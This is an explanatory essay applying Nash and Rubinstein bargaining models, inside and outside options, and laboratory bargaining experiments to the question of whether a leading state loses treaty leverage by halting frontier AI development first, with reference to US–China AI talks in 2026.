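# Outside options and shifting power in bargaining models of AI treaties

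## What is being bargained over when states discuss an AI treaty?

An AI treaty is an agreement between states to limit how they develop or use artificial intelligence. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A small number of companies train these models on very large clusters of specialised chips. Nearly all of these companies are in the United States or China, so a treaty between those two states would cover most frontier AI development.

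The proposals are driven more by worry about future AI models than about today's. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, explains this worry. AI models already help build their successors, and they may soon reach recursive self-improvement, in which a model improves itself without human help. Development could then outpace human oversight and lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human capacities. Superintelligence is a stage beyond AGI, in which AI is far better than the best people at nearly every mental task, including AI research and military planning.

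Governments now use the word "superintelligence" much more loosely. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to call AI in general "super intelligence", the term President Donald Trump prefers. A month later *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US standards and security agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, applied the term to the AI agents that companies already train and test. A treaty to prevent superintelligence in the stronger sense would have to restrict the work that leads to it, chiefly training ever more capable models.

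A state could also halt that work alone, meaning that it stops developing more capable frontier AI before any treaty obliges it to. Its government would forbid companies on its territory to train models beyond the current level. The companies could still sell their existing models, the armed forces could still use them, and the chips, data centres and engineers would still be there if the government changed its mind. A halt would not stop development abroad. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) describes slowdowns that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in September 2026. These were smaller than a halt, because each was a single company's decision and did not bind its competitors.

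### The talks in late 2026

Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to any limits on its development. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Their September summit in Washington produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is not clear which incidents would qualify. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve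 humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Why a treaty is a bargain as well as a promise

James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) argues that on almost any issue, states must agree on terms before they can enforce them, and that the two problems interact. Fearon thought that discussions of arms control, which tend to focus on cheating and how to detect it, overlooked the first problem. States that care a great deal about the future have more to lose from a breakdown, which makes a deal easier to enforce. But they also have more reason to hold out for good terms, because they will have to live with them for longer. A treaty that is expected to last may therefore take longer to reach.

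The United States and China both "have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe" from AI, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, though she added that both also prize AI as a means of competing. The Center for American Progress suggests a more self-interested motive for China. An AI system out of control could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and the party probably thinks a rushed American company is more likely to produce one than a Chinese company is. This is a conjecture about what Chinese leaders believe, but if it is right, China would value American restraint regardless of what China does in return.

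States that all want a treaty may still want very different ones. One example is a limit on compute, the computing power used to train a model. A cap at the level of today's largest training runs would keep the leading state ahead. If the cap applied only to the most advanced work and left room beneath it, the state behind could catch up. Both versions might be equally good at preventing a catastrophe, but the leading state would clearly prefer the first and the other state the second. Bessent made the American preference fairly clear in November when he said, as AsiaOne reported, that US companies needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

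Inspections raise a similar conflict. To check a compute limit, inspectors would need to see some of what runs in foreign data centres, and the state with the better models has more secrets to lose. The state that is behind has its own complaint. Before the September talks, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published a commentary that many readers took as a list of Chinese conditions. It called on the United States to prove first that any rules would bind American companies equally, and to subject those companies to outside audits. The Center for American Progress considers this demand mostly met already, citing among other things an Illinois law that will require independent audits of frontier models from 2028. The commentary also called for a distinction between a "genuine security threat" and mere technological competition, and much of the bargaining would be about where to draw that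 line.

An AI treaty could also address disputes over chips and the copying of models. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese officials regard the restrictions as an attempt to hold their country back. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened them again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. American officials accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy some of its abilities cheaply. A state that is ahead might offer chips, or access to its models and a share of the income from them, in return for a limit that preserves its lead. Negotiations over AI safety can therefore cover several issues, and states can trade concessions on one for concessions on another.

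Some parts of a treaty would require little sacrifice from either side. The Center for American Progress proposes that both countries publish their research on alignment and control (methods for keeping AI systems acting as their developers intend), arguing that better methods give no lasting competitive advantage. Agreement on such issues is worth having, but it is weak evidence of how the two governments would settle issues where one side's gain is the other's loss.

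### The vocabulary of bargaining

The sale of a house can introduce the terms economists use for these situations. Suppose an owner would rather keep her house than sell it for less than $300,000, and a buyer would pay at most $360,000. A party's fallback is what it can expect if there is no deal. Here the owner would keep a house worth $300,000 to her, and the buyer would keep his money and gain nothing. A payoff is a number for how much a party values an outcome, and the pair of payoffs the two sides get if they never agree, here (300,000, 0), is called the disagreement point.

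If a house is worth $300,000 to its owner and $360,000 to a buyer, selling it creates a surplus of $60,000. The price determines how they split the surplus but doesn't change its size. At $310,000 the buyer gets $50,000 of it and the owner $10,000; at $350,000 those shares are reversed. Any price from $300,000 to $360,000 leaves both at least as well off as no sale, so this is the range of acceptable deals. The range doesn't determine which of those prices they will settle on, and they can lose the sale by fighting over that.

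If a second buyer makes a firm offer of $320,000, the owner can break off the talks and take it. This offer is her outside option, the payoff a side gets by leaving the talks for good. It rules out any price below $320,000, but bargaining models differ on whether it would also raise a price that was already heading for $330,000.

Or suppose there is no second buyer, but a lodger pays the owner $1,500 a month until she sells. The rent is her inside option, the payoff a side receives while talks continue without agreement. It gives her less reason to hurry than a buyer who is paying for a hotel.

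An AI treaty needs two parties as well. The leader is the state ahead in frontier AI, which may halt first, and the rival is the state behind. In late 2026 the United States is the leader and China the rival, but the reasoning applies to any two states in those positions. Write d_L for what the leader gets if the two never agree, and d_R for what the rival gets. Each number has to sum up a great deal: the chance of winning the race, the money spent on it, and the risk that it ends in an accident or a war. If a treaty would be worth V to the two states together, then

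surplus = V − d_L − d_R

and a treaty that gives the leader a payoff of x, and the rival the remaining V − x, is acceptable to both when

d_L ≤ x ≤ V − d_R.

Suppose a treaty is worth 100 in total, and that without it the leader expects 40 and the rival 20. The surplus is 100 − 40 − 20 = 40, and the leader's payoff under a treaty both accept can be anywhere from 40 to 80. If the two states together expected more than 100 without a treaty, there would be no surplus and no treaty that both would sign. This calculation assumes that the states can compensate each other for losses, for instance with chips or money. In practice, the loss of some things, such as military superiority, may be hard to compensate for.

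The leader's outside option might be to abandon the talks and form a pact with its allies, or to sabotage the rival's data centres. Its inside option is what it gets while the talks continue, which depends on the income from its models, their military uses, and whether its lead grows or shrinks. A leader that keeps developing new models during the talks keeps receiving these benefits. If it halts development, it gives up some of them, though it may still be able to restart if the talks collapse. How easily it could resume therefore determines which of the two options a halt weakens, and for how long.

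### Two claims about halting first

People who doubt that the leader can both halt and get a treaty give one of two different reasons.

According to the leverage claim, a halt weakens the leader's fallback and so the terms it can get. While the leader races, the rival will give something up to avoid losing. Once the leader has stopped, the rival is less likely to lose and can wait. In the numbers above, a halt might cut the leader's fallback from 40 to 25. The leader would then accept a treaty worth 30, which it would have refused before, and a rival that knows this can offer it. If the halt also raises the rival's fallback, say from 20 to 30, the most the leader could hope for drops from 80 to 70. A rival that mainly feared an accident in an American laboratory would have received much of what it wanted without conceding anything.

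The political argument against halting is similar to the leverage claim, but it concerns the race itself rather than the treaty that might follow. Trump has resisted calls to slow down on the ground that it would help China catch up, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026). The Center for American Progress quotes Bessent as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The leverage claim assumes that the leader is worse off without a treaty after halting than before, which some advocates of a halt would reject. If racing is dangerous enough to the leader itself, a halt could leave its fallback unchanged or even improve it.

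The power-shift claim is about whether any terms would last. A power shift is a change over time in each side's chance of winning a conflict. If AI could make one state overwhelmingly strong within a year or two, that state could promise today to share the benefits and respect the other's security, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it was strong. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides prefer fails because one of them can't be trusted to keep it later. The idea comes from the study of war, where Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) used it to help explain why states fight when a settlement could spare both of them the damage.

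The two claims lead to different advice. If the leverage claim is right, acceptable treaties exist, and the leader should seek a good one by agreeing to halt only in exchange for concessions. If the power-shift claim is right, a better bargaining position is of little use, because the rival would not trust the treaty whatever its terms. Continuing to develop AI to bargain from strength could make things worse, since the development itself shifts power. The leverage claim depends on how much, and how soon, a halt lowers the leader's fallback relative to the rival's, while the power-shift claim depends on how much stronger one side could become before the other had time to respond.

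### What a formal model can settle

A formal model of bargaining lists the players, the moves open to each, what each knows, and the payoff each receives from every outcome. It also includes a rule for how the players choose, usually that each does the best it can given what the others do. The outcome follows mathematically from these assumptions, so anyone who disputes the result has to say which assumption is wrong.

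Models are most useful for refuting sweeping claims. A single model with reasonable assumptions in which halting doesn't leave the leader with a worse deal is enough to refute the claim that it always does. Working through a model can also reveal that an argument depends on a detail its supporters never mentioned, such as whether the leader has its advantage during the talks or only after walking out of them.

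Mathematics cannot establish that the United States and China resemble the players in these models. Nobody can observe d_L or d_R, and officials may misjudge even their own. The simplest models treat a state as one person with one set of aims, but AsiaOne reported that Bessent had to play down differences with the US commerce secretary over chip restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen summit. The standard models also assume that the players know what they are dividing. American and Chinese officials have yet to agree on what counts as a genuine security threat, and the Center for American Progress cites researcher Zilan Qian's observation that "loss of control" has many different definitions in China. The numbers in a worked example therefore illustrate how a mechanism operates and do not estimate what either government would gain or lose.

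## In Nash's model, what does a leader lose by halting first?

If a treaty is worth 100 and the fallbacks are worth 40 to the leader and 20 to the rival, both would sign any treaty that gives the leader between 40 and 80. To work out what the leader would lose by halting, we have to predict which acceptable treaty the two would settle on with and without the halt. The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard way to do this. According to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), he first worked it out as an undergraduate, in a paper for an international economics course.

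### The axioms and the formula

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash listed a few conditions, or axioms, that any reasonable prediction should meet, and proved that only one rule meets them all. He did not model offers and counteroffers.

One axiom is efficiency: the two sides will not settle on a deal if another available deal would be better for both. Another is symmetry, which gives the two sides equal payoffs if swapping their names would change nothing. Nash's payoffs are utilities, numbers that record how a party ranks outcomes and gambles over outcomes. These numbers have no natural zero or unit, so Nash also required that changing the zero or unit of one side's payoffs should not change the deal. The last axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, says that ruling out deals the two sides would not have chosen should not change the deal they choose. For example, if two states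 would agree on a certain compute limit and then learn that some other treaty on their list is impossible to verify, they should still choose that limit as long as it is available.

The only rule that satisfies all four axioms is to choose the deal with the largest product of gains, where each side's gain is its payoff minus its fallback. Nash's proof starts by measuring each side's payoff from its fallback, in units that make the deal with the largest product worth exactly 1 to each side. No available deal can then give the two sides more than 2 in total. If one did, some gamble between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The available deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set in which no total exceeds 2. By efficiency and symmetry, the two sides would choose (1, 1) from this larger set, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives they would also choose it from the original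 set.

The rule becomes very simple when the two states can divide a fixed total V in any proportion. If the leader gets x and the rival gets V − x, the product of their gains is

(x − d_L)(V − x − d_R).

The two factors always add up to the surplus, V − d_L − d_R. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, as 5 × 5 is more than 4 × 6. Each side therefore gets its fallback plus half the surplus, and the leader's payoff is

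x = d_L + (V − d_L − d_R)/2 = (V + d_L − d_R)/2.

Nash's solution here is the midpoint of the acceptable range. The leader that would accept anything from 40 to 80 gets 60, and the house worth $300,000 to its owner and $360,000 to a buyer sells for $330,000.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a different solution. The choice of axioms doesn't affect the formula above, however. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position*, point out that all the well-known axiomatic solutions coincide when two risk-neutral bargainers divide a fixed sum.

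### What a halt does to the terms

In the formula, the leader's payoff depends on the difference between the two fallbacks, not on their level. The leader's payoff from the treaty falls by half a unit for each unit that a halt takes from the leader's fallback or adds to the rival's. The table applies this to a treaty worth 100.

| If there is no treaty | Leader's fallback | Rival's fallback | Surplus | Leader's payoff under a treaty | Rival's payoff under a treaty |
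|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 30 | 20 | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| Leader halts, rival gains | 10 | 40 | 50 | 35 | 65 |
| Leader halts, rival loses too | 10 | 0 | 90 | 55 | 45 |

If the leader halts while the rival keeps developing AI, the leader's fallback might fall by 20 and the rival's rise by 20. The leader's payoff under a treaty then drops from 55 to 35. The simplest form of the leverage claim is therefore correct within Nash's model.

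But the leader's fallback also falls to 10 in the last row, and there its terms do not change. The rival's fallback might fall too if the rival had relied on copying the leader's models, or if the leader tightened its chip controls when it halted. A halt therefore worsens the leader's terms only if it lowers the leader's fallback relative to the rival's.

All of these payoffs assume that the two states reach a deal. A leader might accept the worse terms that come with halting if it thinks a halt would make a deal more likely. Let p be the chance of a treaty if the leader races, and q the chance if it halts. A leader that races expects 55p + 30(1 − p), or 30 + 25p. A leader that halts while the rival gains expects 10 + 25q. Halting is better only if q exceeds p by more than 0.8, so the halt would have to turn a very unlikely treaty into an almost certain one. If the rival loses ground as well,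 a leader that halts expects 10 + 45q. In that case, if a treaty has a 50 percent chance under a race, halting is better if it raises that chance above about 72 percent.

### When a halt leaves nothing to negotiate

A halt could also prevent a deal by raising the rival's fallback until the two fallbacks add up to V or more. If the leader's fallback after a halt is 10, this happens once the rival expects at least 90 without a treaty and so gains nothing by signing.

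When both states race, their fallbacks of 30 and 20 leave half of the possible 100 unrealised, because the states duplicate each other's spending and risk an accident or a war. A treaty is valuable because it avoids this waste. If the leader's halt already avoids most of it, the fallbacks add up to most of the 100, and a treaty has little left to add. This could happen if the rival thinks that the danger comes mainly from the leader's haste and that it can develop AI safely by itself. Even then, the rival might make some concessions for an assurance that the leader will not start again.

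### When the leader would rather not race

Without a treaty, the leader in the table does better by racing than by halting. Suppose instead that racing is so dangerous to the leader that its fallback is 5 if both states race and 10 if it halts, while the rival's fallback is 0 if both race and 40 if the leader halts. Halting now doubles the leader's fallback, but the formula still gives the leader worse terms, 35 instead of 52.5, because the rival's fallback rises by much more.

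This leader loses nothing by halting before the talks, even though 35 is 17.5 less than 52.5. It would get 52.5 only if the rival believed it would race after the talks failed. But the leader would then get 5 by racing and 10 by halting, so it would halt, and its threat to race is not credible. A rival that understands this will treat 10 and 40 as the real fallbacks and hold out for 65, which leaves the leader with 35 whether or not it halts early.

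The leader could get 52.5 if it could bind itself to race. Nash's 1950 paper does not cover this possibility, because it deals only with cases in which neither side can affect the other's welfare without the other's consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats matter. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce 2007) describes the result as a game in two stages. First, each side independently chooses a threat, which is what it will do if there is no agreement. The two threats together determine the disagreement point. The sides then divide the gains over that point by Nash's 1950 rule.

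Each side chooses its threat for its effect on the final deal. When the total can be divided between them, the leader wants d_L − d_R to be as large as possible, and the rival wants it to be as small as possible. If the rival will continue its own development whatever the leader does, the difference is 5 − 0 = 5 if the leader races and 10 − 40 = −30 if it halts. The leader therefore threatens to race, because racing would lower its own payoff by 5 but the rival's by 40.

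This only works if the leader cannot back out. In a 1994 seminar on Nash's work (Kuhn et al.), John Harsanyi defined cooperative games, the kind Nash's bargaining theory covers, as those in which players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. Governments have no ready way to make an irrevocable threat, but *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) discusses how they might come close. In its basic example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller must then take $16,000 or lose the sale. Similarly, a government gains a firm position if its legislature has fixed the terms by law and will not meet again in time to change them. Officials can also stir up public opinion until any concession would look like appeasement.

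A US law that required frontier development to continue until China signed a treaty would be a commitment of this kind. Treasury Secretary Bessent's public statement that the United States "can't pause" is a much weaker commitment, though it might make a later pause more embarrassing. Schelling warned that both sides can make such commitments, and that there will be no deal if their commitments are incompatible. Without a deal, a leader that had committed itself to a dangerous race would have to continue it.

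A reputation for stubbornness might replace a formal commitment. In Abreu and Pearce's (2015) *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, two sides bargain over many rounds, and what each does in a round affects the other, as when countries set their own pollution policies before they sign a treaty. There is a small chance that either side is stubborn and will never change its demand. An ordinary player can pretend to be stubborn by demanding its share under Nash's theory of threats and carrying out its threat in every round until the other side gives in. This guarantees it almost all of that share. Abreu and Pearce add that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in such repeated games than in Nash's original setting. For AI, the drawback is that the leader would have to race throughout the talks. If every month of racing carries some risk of catastrophe,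 the leader might not survive long enough to benefit from its reputation.

The same reasoning applies to a leader that really would prefer to race, with a fallback of 30 instead of 10. Its threat to race is credible without any commitment, so it can lose something by halting. How much it loses depends on what it could do if the talks failed. If it could resume at once with its lead intact, the fallbacks would still be 30 and 20, and it would still get 55. If the rival had closed part of the gap in the meantime, making the fallbacks 20 and 30, the leader would get 45. Only a halt it could not undo would reduce its payoff to 35. Nash's formula leaves out how long the talks last and what each side receives during them. Models that follow the offers over time can give a different answer, especially about a fallback that a side can get only by walking out.

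### How much depends on the assumptions

The formula assumes that whatever one state gives up is worth just as much to the other. Suppose instead that each unit the leader gives up is worth only half a unit to the rival, because chips and money are poor compensation for having weaker military AI. A treaty that gives the leader x now gives the rival (100 − x)/2. If both race, with fallbacks of 30 and 20, the leader can get anything from 30 to 60, and Nash's rule gives it 45. After a halt that changes the fallbacks to 10 and 40, the range is 10 to 20 and the leader gets 15. The leader now loses 30 by halting instead of 20, because it has to give up two units for each unit the rival's fallback has gained. If a prize can't be divided, Nash's model lets the two sides settle the matter with a lottery, but it is hard to imagine two governments drawing lots for the lead in AI.

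Nash also assumed that each side fully knows the other's preferences. If they disagree about the fallbacks, they may both follow his rule and still fail to reach a deal. A leader that believes its own fallback is 30 and the rival's is 20 will expect 55. A rival that thinks the leader is too frightened to race may put the leader's fallback at 10 and its own at 40, and expect 65. Together they want 120 out of 100. A halt could make the disagreement worse if the leader was ready to resume but the rival took the halt as proof that it was afraid.

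Nash's symmetry axiom builds in equal bargaining skill, which turns out to matter less for the cost of a halt. Without this axiom, the leader gets some share θ of the surplus, which need not be half:

x = d_L + θ(V − d_L − d_R).

A skilled leader with θ = 0.7 gets 65 if both race and 45 if it halts while the rival gains. It gets better terms than an average negotiator in both cases, but it still loses 20 by halting. Attitudes to risk can also produce an unequal split. In the model in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020), each side chooses how tough to be, and being tougher raises the risk that talks break down. The more risk-averse side gets less.

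### How strongly people respond to fallbacks in experiments

Nash's formula predicts that an extra £1 in a person's own fallback raises that person's share by 50p, and that an extra £1 in the other person's fallback lowers it by 50p. The sizes of the two effects add up to a combined response of 1. This prediction is easy to test in a laboratory.

Anbarci and Feltovich tested this with 176 people, mostly students, at the University of Aberdeen. Each pair had £10 to divide. Both people first spent five minutes converting strings of letters into numbers, and each earned 15p per completed string as a fallback, to be received if the pair failed to agree. One person in each pair usually had much longer strings, so the fallbacks tended to differ. In some pairs, each person then made a single demand at the same moment, and both received what they had demanded if the total was £10 or less. Other pairs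 had about two minutes to exchange proposals, which is closer to a negotiation.

People responded to the fallbacks less than the formula predicts. Among pairs that reached a deal by exchanging proposals, the combined response was 0.675 when neither fallback exceeded £5 and 0.87 when one did. With simultaneous demands, the figures were only 0.25 and 0.72. Much of the shortfall came from the appeal of an equal split. Among deals reached by exchanging proposals, 42 percent were exactly £5 each when neither fallback exceeded £5, compared with only 8 percent when one did.

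Earlier experiments that Anbarci and Feltovich review also found that people respond less to their fallbacks than predicted. In their own 2013 study, which assigned fallbacks at random, the response was about 60 percent of the predicted level when people could exchange proposals and 40 percent when they could not. Fischer, Güth and Pull found a response of about three quarters of the predicted level in 2007. Hoffman and Spitzer reported in 1982 that many people who bargained face to face split the money equally, even though one of them could have had about 80 percent of it without an agreement.

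A response of 0.675 would weaken the leverage claim without refuting it. If a halt changed the leader's fallback from 30 to 10 and the other side's from 20 to 40, the leader would lose about 13.5 instead of 20. But a fifth of the pairs that exchanged proposals failed to agree, although every pair had something to gain from a deal. If talks between states can fail in the same way, the leader also risks being left with its reduced fallback and no treaty.

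Students dividing £10 in two minutes are weak evidence of what governments would do. The students all knew that an equal split was £5 each, but nobody knows what half the value of an AI treaty would be. An equal split might therefore appeal less to states, and their response to fallbacks might be closer to Nash's prediction. Or negotiators might be drawn to another obvious solution that has little to do with fallbacks, such as the same compute limit for both countries.

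Bargainers respond more strongly when one fallback exceeds half the total, so relying on fairness is risky for a leader. If a halt raised the rival's fallback to 60, an equal split of 100 would leave it worse off than no treaty, and the leader could no longer expect the rival to accept an equal split.

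## In Rubinstein's model, when does a weaker fallback matter?

A state may receive its fallback during the talks or only after walking out. To find out whether this timing matters, we need a model of the talks. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) supplied the standard one. Two players have to divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes a counteroffer. They take turns proposing until one accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds.

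Both players lose from delay, and a discount factor measures how much. For a player with a discount factor of 0.9, a deal reached one round later is worth 90 percent as much. Rubinstein also ruled out threats that are not credible. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives the example of a player who calls an offer final but would gain nothing by sticking to it. The solution is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is its best choice at every stage the talks might reach.

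### From offers to shares

Suppose the leader makes the first offer. Let a be the leader's discount factor and b the rival's. Let x be the leader's share when the leader proposes, and y the rival's share when the rival proposes.

If the rival rejects an offer, it can propose next and get y one round later, which is worth by to it now. The leader therefore has to offer by and no more, which leaves it with

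x = 1 − by.

When the rival proposes, it has to offer the leader ax for the same reason, so

y = 1 − ax.

Putting the second equation into the first gives x = 1 − b + abx, and so

x = (1 − b)/(1 − ab).

If both discount factors are 0.9, the leader gets 0.1/0.19, or 0.526, and the rival gets 0.474. If the leader's discount factor drops to 0.8 and the rival's stays at 0.9, the leader gets 0.1/0.28, or 0.357. In both cases the rival accepts the first offer, because it is worth as much to the rival as waiting would be.

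This calculation assumes that a player gets the same share every time it proposes. A proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton removes that assumption. Let m be the least the leader could get in any equilibrium when it proposes, and M the most the rival could get when it proposes. The rival will accept any offer above bM, so m is at least 1 − bM. The leader can get at least am by rejecting an offer, so M is at most 1 − am. Together, these bounds imply m is at least (1 − b)/(1 − ab). The same reasoning with "least" and "most" exchanged shows that the leader can't get more than this, so there is only one equilibrium.

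The leader's extra 0.026 when both sides are equally patient comes from making the first offer, and it disappears as the time between offers shrinks. The shares then depend only on how fast delay reduces each side's payoff. If the leader's payoff falls at 20 percent a year and the rival's at 10 percent, the leader gets 10/(10 + 20), or a third. If the rates are equal, each side gets half, as in Nash's solution. In the lecture slides *Behavioural Economics*, Crawford (2013) calls this agreement between two such different theories "a remarkable coincidence".

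### What delay costs a leader that has halted

In this model, a side is patient if it loses little by reaching the same deal later. Suppose the leader halts AI development while the rival continues, so the leader's lead shrinks as they talk. A treaty that would have preserved a two-year lead preserves only a one-year lead if signed later, so it is worth less to the leader. If each round of talks reduces the treaty's value to the leader by 20 percent instead of 10 percent, the leader's payoff from a treaty worth 100 falls from 52.6 to 35.7. The leverage claim is correct in this case, although the calculation doesn't include the leader's fallback.

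A halt can also make the leader more patient. If the leader feared an accident in its own laboratories, each month of racing left it worse off, and a halt removes that loss. The leader's payoff then rises from 35.7 to 52.6, the reverse of the earlier change.

The rival may be the less patient side. If its discount factor is 0.8 and the leader's is 0.9, the leader gets 71.4. The rival might fear losing control of its own AI as it rushes to catch up, or need advanced chips soon for data centres it has already started building. A halt by the leader would relieve neither pressure. But if the rival mainly feared an accident in the leader's laboratories, a halt would make it more patient and the leader's terms worse.

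These results depend on delay reducing each side's payoff by a percentage. Rubinstein also considered players who each lose a fixed amount per round. If the leader proposes first and loses 1 unit a round while the rival loses 2, the leader gets all 100. If the leader loses 3 and the rival 2, the leader gets only 2. A halt that raised the leader's loss per round from just below the rival's to just above it would therefore eliminate nearly all of the leader's share.

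In experiments, people have followed Rubinstein's extreme prediction for fixed costs much more closely than his moderate one for discounting. Zwick and Mak's *Gaming with Fairness* reviews a 1990 experiment by Weg and colleagues in which pairs divided 60 Israeli shekels that lost value with each rejection. When the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.5, the model predicted that the first mover would get 91 percent if patient and 18 percent if impatient. Offers stayed close to an equal split, and patient first movers got slightly less than impatient ones. Rapoport and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with fixed costs of 0.1 and 2.5 shekels a round. With experience, the players with the lower cost generally got almost everything, as Rubinstein had predicted.

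Zwick and Mak attribute the difference to what the weaker player can achieve by stalling. When the pie shrinks, a player who keeps refusing eventually reduces both payoffs to nothing, which makes them equal. With fixed costs, every further round widens the gap. A leader that falls further behind its rival each month is closer to the fixed-cost case, because it can't make the outcome more equal by refusing to sign, so it shouldn't count on the equal splits seen in the shrinking-pie experiment.

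### Which payoffs belong in the disagreement point

So far, we have assumed that neither side receives anything during the talks or after they fail. To add fallbacks, we have to know how the talks might fail. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two models of alternating offers. The players settle in one model because they dislike waiting, and in the other because each rejection risks a breakdown in the talks. As the pressure to settle becomes very small, the outcomes of both models approach Nash's solution, but with different disagreement points.

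If the sides want to agree because they are impatient, the disagreement point is what each would get if the talks went on forever. In a wage dispute, that is what the workers and the firm receive during the strike, such as payments from the union's strike fund. If the sides want to agree because the talks might break down, the disagreement point is what each would get after an outside event ended them. For two states, that event could be a change of government or a military clash. In neither case does the disagreement point include what a side could get by choosing to leave, such as a striker's wage in another job. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein note that economists commonly include it anyway when they model wage negotiations.

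Most real talks involve both impatience and a risk of breakdown. If talks pay nothing while they last, each side's entry in the disagreement point is

(breakdown payoff) × λ/(λ + ρ),

where λ is the yearly rate of breakdown and ρ is the rate at which the side discounts the future. Suppose breakdown would leave the leader with 30 and the rival with 20 if both raced, and with 10 and 40 if the leader had halted. If breakdown is by far the greater pressure, the full payoffs count, and the halt reduces the leader's payoff under a treaty from 55 to 35, as in Nash's formula. If λ and ρ are both 10 percent, only half of each payoff counts, and the leader's payoff falls from 52.5 to 42.5. If there is no risk of breakdown, it stays at 50. A weaker fallback therefore costs the leader more in a crisis that could end the talks at any moment than in calm talks that either side could continue for years.

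### When a side can get its fallback only by leaving

Now suppose that nothing interrupts the talks and nobody earns anything while they last, but either side may leave after rejecting an offer. If the two sides are equally patient and make offers quickly, the rival would get 50 by staying. If it could get only 40 by leaving, its threat to leave is not credible, and the leader has no reason to raise its offer. If the rival could get 60 by leaving, the leader has to offer 60 to prevent it from doing so. The leader needn't offer more, because the rival already does as well by signing as by leaving.

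Under the outside option principle, a side's option to leave changes the deal only if leaving is worth more than what that side would get without the option. The table shows how much difference the option makes when a treaty is worth 100.

| Leader's and rival's fallbacks | Leader's payoff if these are the disagreement point | Leader's payoff if the states can get them only by leaving |
|---|---|---|
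| 30 and 20 | 55 | 50 |
| 10 and 40 | 35 | 50 |
| 10 and 60 | 25 | 40 |

A halt that lowers the leader's fallback from 30 to 10 and raises the rival's from 20 to 40 lowers the leader's payoff by 20 units in Nash's model but doesn't change it in Rubinstein's. Even when the rival's option is worth 60, the leader gets more than it would under Nash's formula, because the two sides don't split the remaining surplus. If each side could get more than half by leaving, there would be no deal.

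The principle is a sound argument against the claim that weakening the leader's fallback must worsen its terms, but it depends on the order of moves. In the standard version, a player can leave only after hearing and rejecting an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to improve it. Shaked studied what happens if a player can instead leave after its own offer is rejected, as when a dealer on the telephone says "take it or I hang up". The threat to leave is then credible in some equilibria but not in others, so the model no longer predicts a single deal. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein found it worrying that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had reached strikingly different conclusions with a related model.

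The prediction is also weaker when the outside option is a deal with a third party. If a seller faces one buyer who values a good at 100 and another who values it at 40, the principle predicts a price of 50, because 40 is less than half of 100. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* shows that very patient players could settle on any price from 50 to 100. A leader that could form a pact with its allies instead of its rival might likewise do better than the principle predicts, even if the pact would be worth less than half as much as the treaty.

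Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, tested the principle against the older practice of putting outside options into Nash's disagreement point. The two predictions differ most clearly when an option is valuable but worth less than half the pie. Such an option should raise its owner's share under the older practice but have no effect under the principle. The principle predicted the results comparatively well.

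A later experiment found that even a worthless option can matter. Weg and Zwick (1994), whose results Zwick and Mak describe, had pairs divide $20 when each round cost one player $2.00 and the other $0.10. Some pairs could also quit, which gave both players nothing and still left them to pay their accumulated costs. A player who cared only about money would never quit, so the option should have changed nothing. But among experienced players, when the low-cost player proposed first, that player got at least 80 percent of the $20 in 59 percent of games without the option and in none with it. Players quit in only 4 of 108 games, so the low-cost players asked for less mostly because quitting was possible.

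This result could hurt or help a halted leader. A rival with a modest outside option might gain more from it than the principle allows. But a leader whose own option had become almost worthless could still limit the rival's demands if the rival thought the leader might walk out in anger.

### Is racing an inside option or an outside option?

Whether the leverage claim holds depends on what kind of fallback racing is. A state benefits from racing while the talks continue, so racing is an inside option. It is also an outside option, because a state would race after leaving the talks. A leader that races during the talks would keep racing if it left, so its two options are the same. If endless talks would be worth 30 to the leader and 20 to the rival, those values are the disagreement point and the leader gets 55.

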